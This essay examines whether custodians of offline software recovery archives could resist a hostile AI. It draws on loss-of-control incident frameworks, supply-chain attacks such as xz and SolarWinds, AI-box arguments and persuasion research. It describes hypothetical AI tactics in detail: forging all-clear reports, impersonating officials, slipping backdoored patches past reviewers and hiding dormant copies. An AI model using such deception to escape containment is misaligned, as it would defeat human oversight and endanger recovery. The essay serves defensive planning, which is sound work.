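# Could the guardians of offline recovery archives resist a persuasive AI?

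## What the custodians guard and what the AI wants

A recovery archive is an offline store of known-good software, hardware designs and records that people could use to rebuild trustworthy computing after other systems had been corrupted. Banks and software companies already keep protected copies against decay, accidents and criminal hackers. It is harder to protect an archive from a hostile AI, meaning a capable system, outside human control and still active, whose aims conflict with the recovery. Such a system would have good reason to break into the archive or spoil it, and if the archive is properly offline, the AI would have to go through its custodians, the people who look after it. Nobody has tested whether custodians could resist an AI that argues, lies, bribes or threatens, so the evidence has to come from related cases.

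### A disaster that can pretend to be over

A hostile AI might be inside the telephones and instruments that people use to check whether it has been defeated. It could forge reports of its own defeat and survive in the machines on which people start to rebuild. War is a closer comparison than a flood, whose end engineers can see, because an enemy can also feign surrender. But an enemy army is not usually inside the equipment that the other side uses to check that the fighting has stopped.

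*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out the order in which responders would have to act when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly, though still possible. Some of these incidents would be accidents, such as automated systems setting one another off faster than people can intervene. In others, an AI would work against the people trying to stop it. These adversarial incidents are the ones an archive's custodians have to plan for.

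The response starts with containment, in which authorities cut the AI off from the data centres, networks, electricity, factories and robots it needs to run. In the most serious class of incident, they would shut down power and production and accept catastrophic harm to the public. Containment stops the damage from growing but may leave the AI in existence, dormant or confined. The next step, threat neutralisation, is to remove the AI itself before anyone lifts the containment measures, because lifting them too early would bring back the original threat. Recovery, which means repairing what the AI and the shutdown have broken, goes best after the AI has been removed, though Gruetzemacher allows that it can begin under containment alone. This makes the custodians' position harder, since a genuine request for the archive could then arrive while the AI still exists.

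Gruetzemacher also expects an adversarial system to fight back during neutralisation. It may have left dormant copies of itself on household devices, ready to restart once containment eases. If it is still running in confinement, it may resort to deception or persuasion. Silence would not show that the AI was gone, because a surviving AI would probably stay hidden, and the longer the quiet lasted, the more tempting it would be to switch everything back on. There would be humanitarian as well as economic pressure to do so, because a long shutdown breaks supply chains and can cut the power to life-support equipment. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing all network and computing infrastructure would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was gone, but he doubts that anyone would choose this unless the damage was already close to existential. A good recovery archive would make that choice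 less daunting, because the builders of the replacements would have something clean to build from.

All this is reasoning about an event that has not happened, and Gruetzemacher's framework leaves out how to detect an incident and how to verify it, which is what the custodians would need most. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. Custodians can therefore hardly count on an agreed way to tell when an incident is over.

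Rebuilding on compromised machines was a problem long before modern AI. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards institute NIST, advises organisations to check their backups for signs of compromise before restoring from them. NIST warns that organisations may also have to replace the hardware if the intruder is highly sophisticated and the full extent of its methods is unknown.

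*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) is the classic demonstration that clean source code is not enough. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions a machine runs. Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, altered a compiler so that it added a secret password of his own whenever it translated the Unix login program. Because that alteration would be visible in the compiler's source, he added another, which made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a clean copy of itself. He could then delete both from the source. Anyone who inspected the code would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler built with the old one would carry the flaw. Custodians who handed out flawless source code for people to compile on whatever machines had survived could therefore give the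 AI a way back in.

### What an archive would hold

The nearest thing to a physical model is the Arctic Code Vault of GitHub, the company that hosts much of the world's open-source software. On 2 February 2020 GitHub took a snapshot of every active public repository, and GitHub (2020) reported that its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data to film. The film should last a thousand years and is stored in a disused coal mine in Svalbard, in the Norwegian Arctic. GitHub also arranged for three libraries, in Oxford, Alexandria and California, to hold copies of some 17,000 of the most important projects. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* describes the finished vault, which contains 188 reels, each with a guide in five languages that a person can read without a computer. The vault also has a "Tech Tree", a selection of mostly human-readable works on how computers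 work and how people make them.

A recovery archive would need most of this and more. Thompson's demonstration implies that it should include ready-to-run compilers, designs for machines simple enough for people to inspect, and records for checking that copies are accurate. It would also need equipment for reading the contents, and that equipment has to be as trustworthy as the film.

American banking has a different model, the Sheltered Harbor standard. According to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor* page, institutions copy critical customer account data into a secure vault every night so that customers can still reach their money after a long outage or a destructive cyberattack. The standard was designed with intelligent human attackers in mind, while GitHub was concerned with decay, history and, more remotely, global catastrophe. Neither project was designed to withstand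 an AI that wants to get in, and no public record has turned up of an archive that was.

The two projects also sit at opposite ends of a trade-off that every recovery archive would face, between keeping its contents current and keeping new material out. Nobody can add a file to the film that Piql wrote in 2020, but the software on it has every security flaw found since. The banks' data is never more than about a day old, because new data enters the vault every night.

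### Reconnection and alteration

A hostile AI could want either of two things from an archive. The first is reconnection, in which somebody links the archive, or a machine that reads it, to a network the AI can reach. Film in a mine has no network port, but the scanner and the computer behind it may well have one. The AI could use that link to erase or corrupt digital holdings, or to infect systems as people rebuilt them. But a request to reconnect would be conspicuous because it contradicts the archive's whole purpose, and a custodian needs no technical skill to see that.

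The other aim is alteration, which means changing, replacing or adding to the contents so that a later recovery goes wrong. The AI can do this without touching the archive if a custodian carries in one file for it, and he may believe that he is doing his job. A "security update" is an ordinary request, because old software does have security holes and a conscientious technician should want to fix them.

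Human attackers have shown how well requests of this kind work. The Hacker News (2025) reported that in September 2025 a maintainer of shared code packages received an email urging him to update his two-factor login details. It appeared to come from npm, the registry that distributes the packages. He followed the link, and the attackers used what he typed to publish a rogue version of his code. The incident affected 20 packages with more than two billion combined weekly downloads. In 2026, attackers posing as company founders invited the maintainer of axios, another npm package, to a Teams meeting. According to heise online's *Fake Teams Update*, an error message during the call prompted him to install an update, which was in fact a program for stealing his credentials.

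The attack on xz, a compression library that many Linux systems include, took more than two years. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) reconstructs it from the project's emails and code. Someone using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first patch in October 2021 and kept making useful contributions. Other correspondents, probably invented, complained that the project's unpaid maintainer was too slow and ought to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. In February 2024, Jia Tan hid a backdoor among the project's test files, whose contents nobody expected to be able to read, and then pressed Linux distributors to take the new version. Debian's developers added that version to their unstable branch within days. Andres Freund, an engineer, exposed the backdoor at the end of March.

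GitHub's February 2020 snapshot could not have contained any of Jia Tan's work. But an archivist who dutifully added the latest xz release in mid-March 2024 would have stored the backdoor as known-good software.

Checking the supplier's signature would not always have helped either. *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response*, a report from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says that Russian intelligence tried out test code in a SolarWinds network-management product and then, from February 2020, injected hidden code into it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA found that the malicious file carried the company's legitimate digital signature. A customer who checked the signature would have correctly concluded that the file came from SolarWinds, but would not have learned that it contained malicious code.

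These cases apply only partly to archives. The targets worked online, and in at least the npm and axios cases one person's credentials were enough, whereas an archive can require a delay and review by several people. We therefore can't infer from these attacks how often custodians would fail. But an archive is worse off in one respect, because nobody runs the software stored in it. Developers were running the new xz every day, some had begun to see odd errors, and Freund caught the backdoor within about five weeks. A bad file in an archive could go unnoticed until the recovery.

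### The custodians

The custodians are all the people with some power over access to the archive or changes to it, including those who hold no keys. For example, IANA, the body that looks after the top level of the internet's naming system, guards a signing key that computers use to check that the address records they receive are genuine. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the secret that protects the backups of this key is split into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The holders come from separate organisations unconnected with the operators, and each must prove once a year that they still have their share. Routine use of the key requires three of seven "crypto officers". The custodians also include the staff who run the secure sites and carry the equipment between them, and the committee that must approve any departure from the policy.

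An emergency can move power from one of these groups to another. If the crypto officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to lapse, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) tells staff to film the proceedings and drill open the safe deposit boxes, so whoever can order the drilling is also a custodian. When the share holders are unavailable, IANA staff can also generate a temporary new key, but an archive has no equivalent option because nobody can generate a new store of software from before the attack.

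The custodians of a recovery archive would include key holders, whose consent opens it, and guards, who decide who enters. They would also include technicians, who could plug in a cable or load a file, and the board that sets the rules. The board might never go near the site, but it could lower the number of consents required or declare an emergency that suspends the usual rules. An AI could try to persuade any of these people, and it might have to if engineers secured the archive well. Gruetzemacher, drawing on Vermeer and Heitzenrater of RAND, describes a strategy of closing off the technical routes so that an AI has to fall back on less certain ones, including human persuasion.

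The example from here on is an archive with seven custodians who each hold a key, modelled loosely on IANA's shares. Any five of them can open the archive, and five must agree to any change in its contents. One custodian also commands the guards, one is the technician who maintains the reading machines, and two sit on the board.

Suppose all seven custodians receive a message saying that the AI is gone, the hospitals need working computers, and the archive must open tonight. If the message is a lie and five of them comply, they commit a false release, which means they open, connect or change the archive when they should have refused. If the message is true and three of them hold out until the archive can no longer serve its purpose, the result is a missed recovery. Telling a genuine request from a forged one is itself a difficult problem.

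False releases and missed recoveries are both dangerous. A false release could destroy the last clean copy of what people need, or corrupt it without anyone noticing. A missed recovery leaves the public in the shutdown that Gruetzemacher describes, even though the remedy is intact in the archive. Custodians who refused every request would never make a false release, but their archive would be useless. This might even suit the AI, which loses nothing if the custodians are too suspicious to use the archive. Rejecting every patch does similar harm more slowly, because the archived software gradually becomes too flawed to rebuild on.

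People who have considered the question disagree about what could protect custodians from a persuasive AI. Some think nobody can safely listen to a sufficiently capable AI, so custodians must never hear from it. Others think a determined person can keep refusing, however good the argument. A third group trusts only procedures and thinks the archive's designers should assume that some custodians will give in, and make sure that this is not enough for the AI to succeed.

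## The view that no custodian who listens is safe

Some people think that a custodian's determination to refuse would be no protection against a sufficiently capable AI, because the AI would talk the custodian out of it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this case in a short dialogue in 2002. One speaker proposes keeping a new AI in sealed hardware, able only to exchange messages with its programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. The other answers that the strength of the box does not matter, because "Humans are not secure." A "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than people do, would talk the programmers into releasing it. When the first speaker protests that he doesn't want to release it and can't see how talk could make him, the other replies that the AI "would make you want to let it out."

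A custodian who resolves in March to keep the archive shut is relying on still wanting it shut in June. If by then she believes that the AI is gone and that patients are dying for lack of working computers, she will open the archive willingly and think her earlier resolution was a mistake. She may not feel manipulated, since coming to believe a well-made lie feels much like learning something. Recruiting stubborn custodians would help little, because they would stay stubborn only while they thought they were right.

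In 2002 Yudkowsky thought such an AI could "probably" take over a human mind through a text-only terminal. He tested the idea in role-play games, whose results he calls anecdotal. His later essay *Shut up and do the impossible* omits the "probably" when it gives the standard reply to people who want to confine an AI, which is that a superintelligence "will simply persuade you to let it out".

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation among the six abilities that would matter most to an AI trying to take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to that part of the book, the AI could use it to escape human control, win support and steer people towards what it wants. Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do together. But he thinks an AI with poor social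 skills could reach that level by using its skill at AI research to improve them. Custodians should therefore find little reassurance in a hostile AI's having been clumsy with people when it was last observed.

Bostrom considers limiting a boxed AI to text, or to yes-or-no answers, and thinks this might help a little. Its keepers could not cut off communication entirely without making the AI useless to them. An archive's custodians need nothing from a hostile AI, so they lose nothing by ignoring it. But they may not recognize it as easily as the keeper of a boxed AI would, because an AI at large could write to a custodian posing as an engineer, a minister or her brother.

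### What the AI would bring to the conversation

Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, list several reasons why an AI might persuade better than a dedicated human. It can draft many replies and send the one it predicts will work best. It never gets tired or impatient, so it can continue a conversation that would exhaust a human persuader, and return as often as it needs to with little effort. It can play a role, such as a mental health professional, and gain more trust than its answers deserve. It can also use what it has learned from everyone it has dealt with before to adjust its approach to each person.

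The last of these would matter a good deal for an archive. If the AI approached the seven custodians in the example one after another, it could use each refusal to prepare for the next conversation. It could also have practised on people in similar jobs elsewhere, while the custodians would probably be facing such an opponent for the first time.

Burtell and Woodside also give reasons for doubt. An AI has no body, and people judge whom to trust partly by manner and gesture. They may distrust a machine because it is a machine, and they may not feel the pressure to conform that they feel with colleagues. Most of this protection depends on the custodian knowing that she is dealing with an AI. Some of it has weakened since 2023, because AI systems now produce convincing voices and video.

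Researchers have since measured the advantage of sheer output. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans, mainly by producing more information more quickly. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A custodian could impose similar limits by accepting only short messages and answering them slowly. Even then, she would face something as persuasive as a coached expert every day. The finding also leaves open how much an AI would gain from a false identity or from practice on earlier targets. Burtell and Woodside argue that AI systems would have those advantages, but they reason from the nature of the systems and report no experiments.

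They do describe one case that resembles a custodian's. In 2022 Google asked an engineer, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. Talking with it convinced him that it was sentient. His supervisor dismissed the idea and put him on leave, and Lemoine then went public. Google had not built LaMDA to convince anyone of this, and the system was far weaker than today's. Lemoine was supposed to examine it critically, but he risked his job on its behalf. He is only one of many people who have tested such systems, though, and he didn't release anything, so his case shows that a system can win over its examiner but not how often this happens.

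### Ten years of contact

An AI that never tires could eventually persuade a custodian even if its chance of success on any one day is very small. If each day's chance of success is p, independent of the other days, the chance of at least one success in n days is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose a custodian who hears from the AI daily has a 0.1% chance of giving in each day. The chance that she gives in at least once passes one half after 693 days, and over ten years, or 3,650 days, it is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵⁰, or about 97%. Keeping the ten-year risk to 1% would require a daily chance of about 1 in 363,000, and no selection board could tell a candidate with that rate from one with a rate a hundred times higher.

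The arithmetic is correct, but nobody has measured the 0.1%, and the result depends mostly on the assumption of independence. The table shows how a custodian's risk changes when the daily chance starts at the same average but then follows different patterns.

| Daily chance of giving in | Risk within one year | Risk within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 31% | 97% |
| Starts at 0.1% and halves each year | 31% | 52% |
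| Starts at 0.1% and doubles each year | 31% | over 99% |
| 1% for one custodian in ten, zero for the others | 10% | 10% |

A custodian might well become harder to persuade with exposure, because she would learn the AI's habits and her colleagues would be on their guard once she had reported one clumsy approach. She might also become easier to persuade, through loneliness or fatigue, or because the AI was learning too. In the attack on xz, Jia Tan spent more than two years building trust before making one attempt, which suggests that each day should not be treated as an independent trial. A sensible hostile AI would probably do the same, since every failed attempt might expose it.

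The argument is weakest under the assumptions in the table's last row. If nine people in ten would never give in, however many times the AI tried, the ten-year risk for a custodian picked at random is 10% instead of 97%. But among seven custodians picked at random, the chance that at least one is susceptible is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%, and nobody would know which one. A single custodian could not open the example archive, though a single technician might be able to plug in a cable.

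Prisons offer a rough check on the numbers. The forum essay *Levels of superpersuasion* observes that people generally don't talk their way out of prison, although security there is imperfect. If each prisoner had a 0.1% chance of doing so each day, a prison with a thousand inmates would lose about one a day. The real rate must be far lower, even though prisoners and guards talk for years. But a guard usually can't release anyone alone, so the prison's procedures explain part of the low rate. The essay also limits its conclusion to persuaders of human intelligence, which are not the kind that worries Yudkowsky.

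### From intelligence to persuasion

Greater intelligence alone doesn't imply that a mind could persuade anyone of anything, as the strongest version of this view claims. *Superintelligence 8* quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objects to Bostrom's claim that a small gain in mental ability gave humans their power over other animals. Davis points out that much larger brain growth before humans appeared had no such effect. Bostrom expects a supercomputer to compare to us as a man does to a mouse, and Davis asks what happens if it compares as an elephant does to a mouse instead.

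An AI that can only send words may also be too constrained to control a custodian. According to *Levels of superpersuasion*, a chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it had only half its pieces, and the AI may be in a similar position. The essay cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence in the universe could find ten words that would make him kill himself. To control a particular person's actions, an AI would have to learn enough about her brain to predict it, then send her enough information to steer it. The brain might be as hard to predict as the weather. Researchers can construct innocent-looking inputs that make an AI model produce an output they choose, but they do this best when they know the model's internal numbers, and nobody can read a custodian's brain that way.

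Commenters on another forum post, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, add that persuasion takes more than words. One recalls that the cult leader Charles Manson used drugs and power games on his followers. Another suspects that AI would overtake humans in mathematics long before persuasion, because evolution trained us hard to persuade one another. The results Clark describes count against that forecast, at least for conversations in text, though an AI could be more persuasive than human experts and still be far from irresistible.

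I think these objections defeat the claim about anyone and anything.

But an AI that wanted the archive open would have a much easier task than talking a stranger into suicide. Custodians are there to open the archive when the time is right, and accepting security updates is an ordinary part of looking after software. The AI would only have to convince them that the time has come or that an update is sound.

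*Levels of superpersuasion* is sceptical, but it allows that an AI could be as persuasive as the most charismatic leaders in history, with a different approach for each listener. Its author would be surprised by anything beyond that, but even this level of persuasion would endanger an archive. The essay adds that such leaders depended heavily on circumstances. Rasputin owed much of his hold over the Russian imperial couple to their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son. During a long shutdown, a custodian with a sick child and no working hospital would be in a similar position, possibly without the AI having arranged it.

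*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* takes the modest version of this view furthest. It cites people who have wrecked their lives out of attachment to existing chatbots, and argues that better systems will sway more ordinary people. The post concedes that the present victims are probably more mentally ill than average. An AI seeking followers among the whole public can pick out such people, but an AI that wants an archive is limited to its few custodians, who have presumably been screened.

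Even the modest version rests on assumptions about human minds. It assumes that for most custodians there is some message, or series of messages, that would lead them to a false release. It also assumes that the AI can find it from what it knows of people in general and of the custodian in particular, without failing so often that it gives itself away, and that the custodian will keep listening for long enough. The last assumption is the only one custodians can do much about, which is why people who hold this view want to prevent the conversation altogether.

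### Arguments nobody has thought of

If a custodian can't imagine what an AI could say to change her mind, as the first speaker in Yudkowsky's dialogue can't, that is only weak evidence that nothing would. If she did think of an argument for opening the archive, she would either find the flaw in it or be persuaded. A custodian who still refuses has therefore considered only arguments that failed to persuade her, and this would be true whether or not there was a winning argument she hadn't thought of.

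Yudkowsky develops the point in *AGI Ruin*, an essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He argues that people understand their own minds poorly and cannot work through every possible conversation. He contrasts this with noughts and crosses, where a superintelligence might be unable to beat a human because anyone can work through the game and prove that a careful player need never lose. He compares the custodian to someone in the thirteenth century who sees the whole design of an air conditioner but cannot tell why the air comes out cold, because it depends on physical laws he has never heard of. Yudkowsky thinks optical illusions, hypnosis and psychosis are signs that human minds have regularities of this kind, which an AI could exploit without its victim understanding how.

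These examples don't show as much as he needs. An illusion changes what people see, but does not make them carry out a chosen task. Hypnosis works on suggestible people who are willing to go along with it, and *Levels of superpersuasion* notes that hypnotists can't make even them do just anything. Unlike the air conditioner, a working perpetual motion machine is impossible, so someone in the thirteenth century who could not imagine one was right, and no amount of intelligence would have produced one. Similarly, an AI can find a winning argument only if the custodian's mind has a weakness it can use. Nobody knows how many people have such a weakness, and a custodian cannot find out whether she does by searching her own imagination.

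## The view that a determined custodian can simply refuse

A custodian can lose an argument with a hostile AI and still keep the archive shut, because it opens only when she turns her key. People who hold this view think she can refuse to turn it for as long as she likes. Economists' models of persuasion give them some support, because in these models a listener who knows what the speaker wants is hard to exploit. Some psychologists also think that ordinary people are much less gullible than their reputation suggests.

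### When talk costs nothing

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a conversation in which an informed speaker sends a message and a listener then chooses an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" when the message costs nothing to send and the listener cannot check it. The listener does know what the speaker wants, and interprets every message accordingly.

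Suppose a hospital asks the custodians for clean computers during a recovery. As far as they know, it is equally likely to need any number from 0 to 100. They want to send exactly what it needs, but the hospital would like ten more. If they believed whatever number it named, it would add ten, so they can't trust the number. The hospital can still tell them truthfully whether its need is small or large, provided that the line between the two falls at 30. If it says "small", they send 15, the average of 0 and 30, and if it says "large", they send 65. A hospital that needs exactly 30 would like 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either word. A hospital with any other need gets closer to the number it wants by telling the truth.

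Some information gets through, but much less than the hospital has. If it wanted 25 or more extra computers, no dividing line would work, and the custodians would learn nothing from its messages. Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions, the speaker always divides the possibilities into ranges and reveals only which range the truth is in. They also showed that messages carry more information when the two sides' interests are more alike. As choongkien explains in *Cheap talk (a formal model)*, when interests diverge widely, only one range is left and the message reveals nothing. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium.

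A hostile AI that wants the archive open would announce that the danger had passed whether or not it had. The announcement therefore gives a custodian no reason to change her beliefs, and she loses nothing by ignoring it.

This is less comforting once the AI writes under a minister's name. Suppose real officials would send an all-clear if the danger were over, and the AI would send an identical one if it were not. The custodian receives the all-clear in either case, so she cannot learn from it whether the danger is over, even when it is genuine. She still loses nothing by ignoring it, in the sense that reading it could not have helped her, but she will need something other than words to know when to open the archive.

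The result also depends on how opposed the two sides' interests are. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade people is to find something that benefits both them and the persuader, then show them true evidence that it does. He thinks AI systems could be superhumanly good at this. A hostile AI and a custodian might both want the electricity back on, in which case what it told her about the power grid could be informative. If she found those messages accurate, she might begin to believe its messages about the archive too, where it has a strong reason to lie.

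### The most that evidence can do

A persuader may also have evidence to show. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) calculates how much showing evidence could sway a perfectly Bayesian listener, who revises her beliefs exactly as the laws of probability require.

Their example is a prosecutor who wants to convict every defendant and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The judge starts out thinking that a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty, and she convicts if the investigation raises this to at least 50%. The prosecutor chooses the investigation (which witnesses to call, which forensic tests to run) but must report its full result honestly. His best choice is one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, it will point to 30 who are guilty and 30 who are not. The judge knows all this, but anyone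 the investigation points to is still exactly 50% likely to be guilty, so she convicts all 60.

The prosecutor has doubled his convictions, but he can't do better. A perfect reasoner's confidence after seeing the evidence must, on average, equal her starting confidence, because if she expected the evidence to raise it, she would have raised it already. Suppose she starts with confidence m and acts only when her confidence is at least t. If she acts with probability q, those occasions alone contribute at least q × t to the average, which is m. So q is at most m/t, which for the judge is 0.3/0.5, or 60%.

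Suppose a custodian thinks there is a 1% chance that the archive ought to open, and will open it only when she is 90% sure. The chance that anyone can persuade her to open it is at most 0.01/0.9, or about 1.1%. In 9,000 such situations, opening would be right in 90, and even the best-designed evidence could persuade her to open it wrongly in only 10 others, because any more would bring her confidence below 90%. She would therefore open it wrongly at most about once in 900 situations, however intelligent the AI was and even if she listened to everything it said.

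A long shutdown could raise this limit without any help from the AI. A threshold of 90% suits a custodian who thinks a false release is nine times as bad as a missed recovery. Robertson extends the courtroom example to a judge who especially dreads convicting the innocent, and finds that such a judge is harder to persuade. But as the public's suffering grows, a custodian may come to fear a false release less, relative to a missed recovery. Suppose months of quiet have raised her m to 50%, and she now thinks a false release is only three times as bad as a missed recovery, so t is 75%. The limit is then 67%, and a quarter of those releases could be false.

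### Where the limit fails

The limit protects a listener who knows how the evidence was produced. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the prosecutor cannot distort or conceal what his investigation finds, and the judge knows which investigation he chose. He also cannot pay her or otherwise change what she stands to gain, whereas a hostile AI would be bound by none of these rules.

Suppose the custodian who starts at 1% receives a report that monitoring stations on three continents have found no trace of the AI. She thinks the report is certain to arrive if the AI is gone, and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of arriving otherwise, because it would be so hard to forge. Her confidence that the AI is gone rises to 91%, and she opens the archive. Her arithmetic is correct, but if the AI can forge the report whenever it likes, it will succeed every time instead of 1.1% of the time.

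So the limit is only as reliable as the custodian's estimate of what the AI can fake, and the AI can influence that estimate beforehand. It may have posed as someone else months earlier and convinced her that such reports are almost impossible to forge. The AI would then have supplied both the evidence and the belief she uses to judge it.

The AI may not need to forge anything. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* explains that since 1981 economists have studied models in which speakers can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. A careful listener in such a model would ask what the speaker had left out. That is harder for a custodian who cannot imagine what might be missing, and the forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* suggests that AI persuasion would often work by highlighting some of the evidence and ignoring the rest.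 For example, the AI might point out a security hole in an archive and propose a patch. A technician could correctly confirm that the hole was real and that the patch closed it, even if the patch also let the AI in.

People also don't reason perfectly. In the experiments that Clark described, reported in full in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had lied or made things up. The answers barely tracked how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners who can't tell which claims are false can't discount them as a Bayesian would.

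### Vigilance

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are hard to fool because they have psychological mechanisms for evaluating what others tell them and rejecting what is false or harmful. He cites the failures of mass persuasion, from Nazi propaganda to American presidential campaigns.

He expects such mechanisms for evolutionary reasons, and his reasoning resembles Crawford and Sobel's. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, he explains that communication must on average benefit listeners as well as speakers, or listeners would evolve to stop listening. Some gazelles jump on the spot in front of the wild dogs that hunt them. Only a fit gazelle can do this, so the dogs can trust the jump as a sign of fitness, even though it comes from an enemy. A foetus, by contrast, tries to take more of its mother's resources than it suits her to give, and it has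 no honest way to signal how much it needs. Both produce vast amounts of hormones, and the mother ends up giving what she would have given anyway.

People accept far more information from one another than other apes do, and they can do so because they check what they hear and who is telling them. Mercier calls this "open vigilance". He thinks that because people today often can't tell where information comes from or argue with its source, it makes sense for them to ignore most of what contradicts their own view. A custodian who received an unexpected message telling her to put an offline archive on a network would therefore be inclined to refuse, and eloquence alone would probably not change her mind.

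But the propaganda in Mercier's examples had to be much the same for millions of people, and it could not reply to their objections. An AI could hold a separate conversation with each of seven custodians. Mercier also thinks good arguments change minds, sometimes dramatically. In laboratory studies, people who are confident of the wrong answer to a logical puzzle switch quite easily when they hear the right argument. His book, as quoted in Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review*, says that persuading people against their inclinations takes "long-established, carefully maintained trust, clearly demonstrated expertise, and sound arguments". In the attack on xz, Jia Tan had earned trust and demonstrated expertise well before the backdoor went in. The reviewer thinks Mercier underestimates how well self-interested deception can work, and the xz case supports that view.

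People may also be less vigilant with a machine than with a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's first answer, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, many people had described an AI's position as fixed or not really an opinion at all, which made arguing with it seem pointless. Little was at stake, and nobody had described the AI as an enemy. Still, knowing that she is talking to a machine may not be enough to put a custodian on her guard.

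In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford points out that AI systems have mostly changed people's minds with evidence and argument, which he thinks is good news for human rationality. This would also reassure custodians if evidence had to be true to persuade people. But Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims an AI made predicted its persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did.

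### Acting against one's own interest

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. Machines far surpass people at chess, where speed of calculation matters, but Narayanan and Kapoor think persuasion depends so much on chance that skilled humans are already close to the best anyone could do. They admit that stating the prediction precisely takes some care, because it isn't clear how much to allow for minor human limitations such as impatience.

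Even if they are right, this gives custodians only modest protection. Trained humans already persuade people to act against their own interests, as happened to the maintainers of the npm and axios packages. An AI that only matched the most persuasive humans would still be a serious threat.

In the 2026 experiments, the AI beat debating champions at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising donations, but this does not refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had said beforehand that they would discount such tests, because listeners give up nothing by agreeing with a claim and people often give to charity of their own accord. Participants in the donation experiment were also giving away part of a £1 bonus. The results do, however, weaken the reason behind the prediction. If skilled humans were already close to the limit of persuasion, some of the 275 people whom Hackenburg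 and colleagues compared individually with the AI should have matched it, and none did. Narayanan and Kapoor had also thought that human slowness did not matter for most tasks, but the AI owed much of its advantage to speed.

One experiment comes closer to what they had in mind. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran a quiz in which participants could earn money, and found that an AI was more persuasive than humans who were paid bonuses for successful persuasion. Participants earned less when the AI steered them towards wrong answers. A retitled version of the paper, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), reports that the AI's advantage varied with the model and with whether the persuasion was truthful, and that it shrank over repeated interactions.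 That decline is mildly encouraging for custodians who would face the same opponent for years.

The people taking the quiz thought they were earning money and did not know that they were acting against their interests. If Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction covers only people who know that an act will harm them, it may well hold, but it would not apply to the custodian, because the AI would try to convince her that opening the archive was her duty. If the prediction also covers people whom the persuader has deceived, the quiz is evidence against it.

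Refusal looks easier outside the laboratory. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, points out that the people in these experiments have volunteered their attention. When one campaign in the 2026 American midterm elections used chatbots to text voters, only 1.7% of them responded. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them once one has it. Nearly all those voters resisted the chatbot without training, by not replying. Custodians could ignore most messages too, but somebody has to read the requests to open the archive, and an AI with only seven people to reach could spend far more effort on each than a campaign spends on a voter.

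### Arguments she cannot fault

A custodian can decline to act on an AI's argument even if she can't find a flaw in it. If she knows that the AI argues better than she can judge, her failure to find a flaw is poor evidence that there is none. Someone watching a card trick in the street can likewise decline to bet on where the queen is without knowing how the dealer makes it disappear. She knows that the dealer is better at hiding cards than she is at following them, and that a rigged game would look just as fair to her.

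The earlier example shows how weak the evidence can be when an argument convinces the custodian. Suppose that a sound argument for opening the archive would always convince her, and that half of the unsound ones would too. If she starts out 1% confident that the argument is sound, being convinced should raise her confidence only to about 2%. To justify 90% confidence, she would have to be fooled by no more than one in 891 unsound arguments. If the AI can make every false case look as good as a true one, her being convinced is no evidence at all, and she loses nothing by ignoring the AI, as with the babbling speaker.

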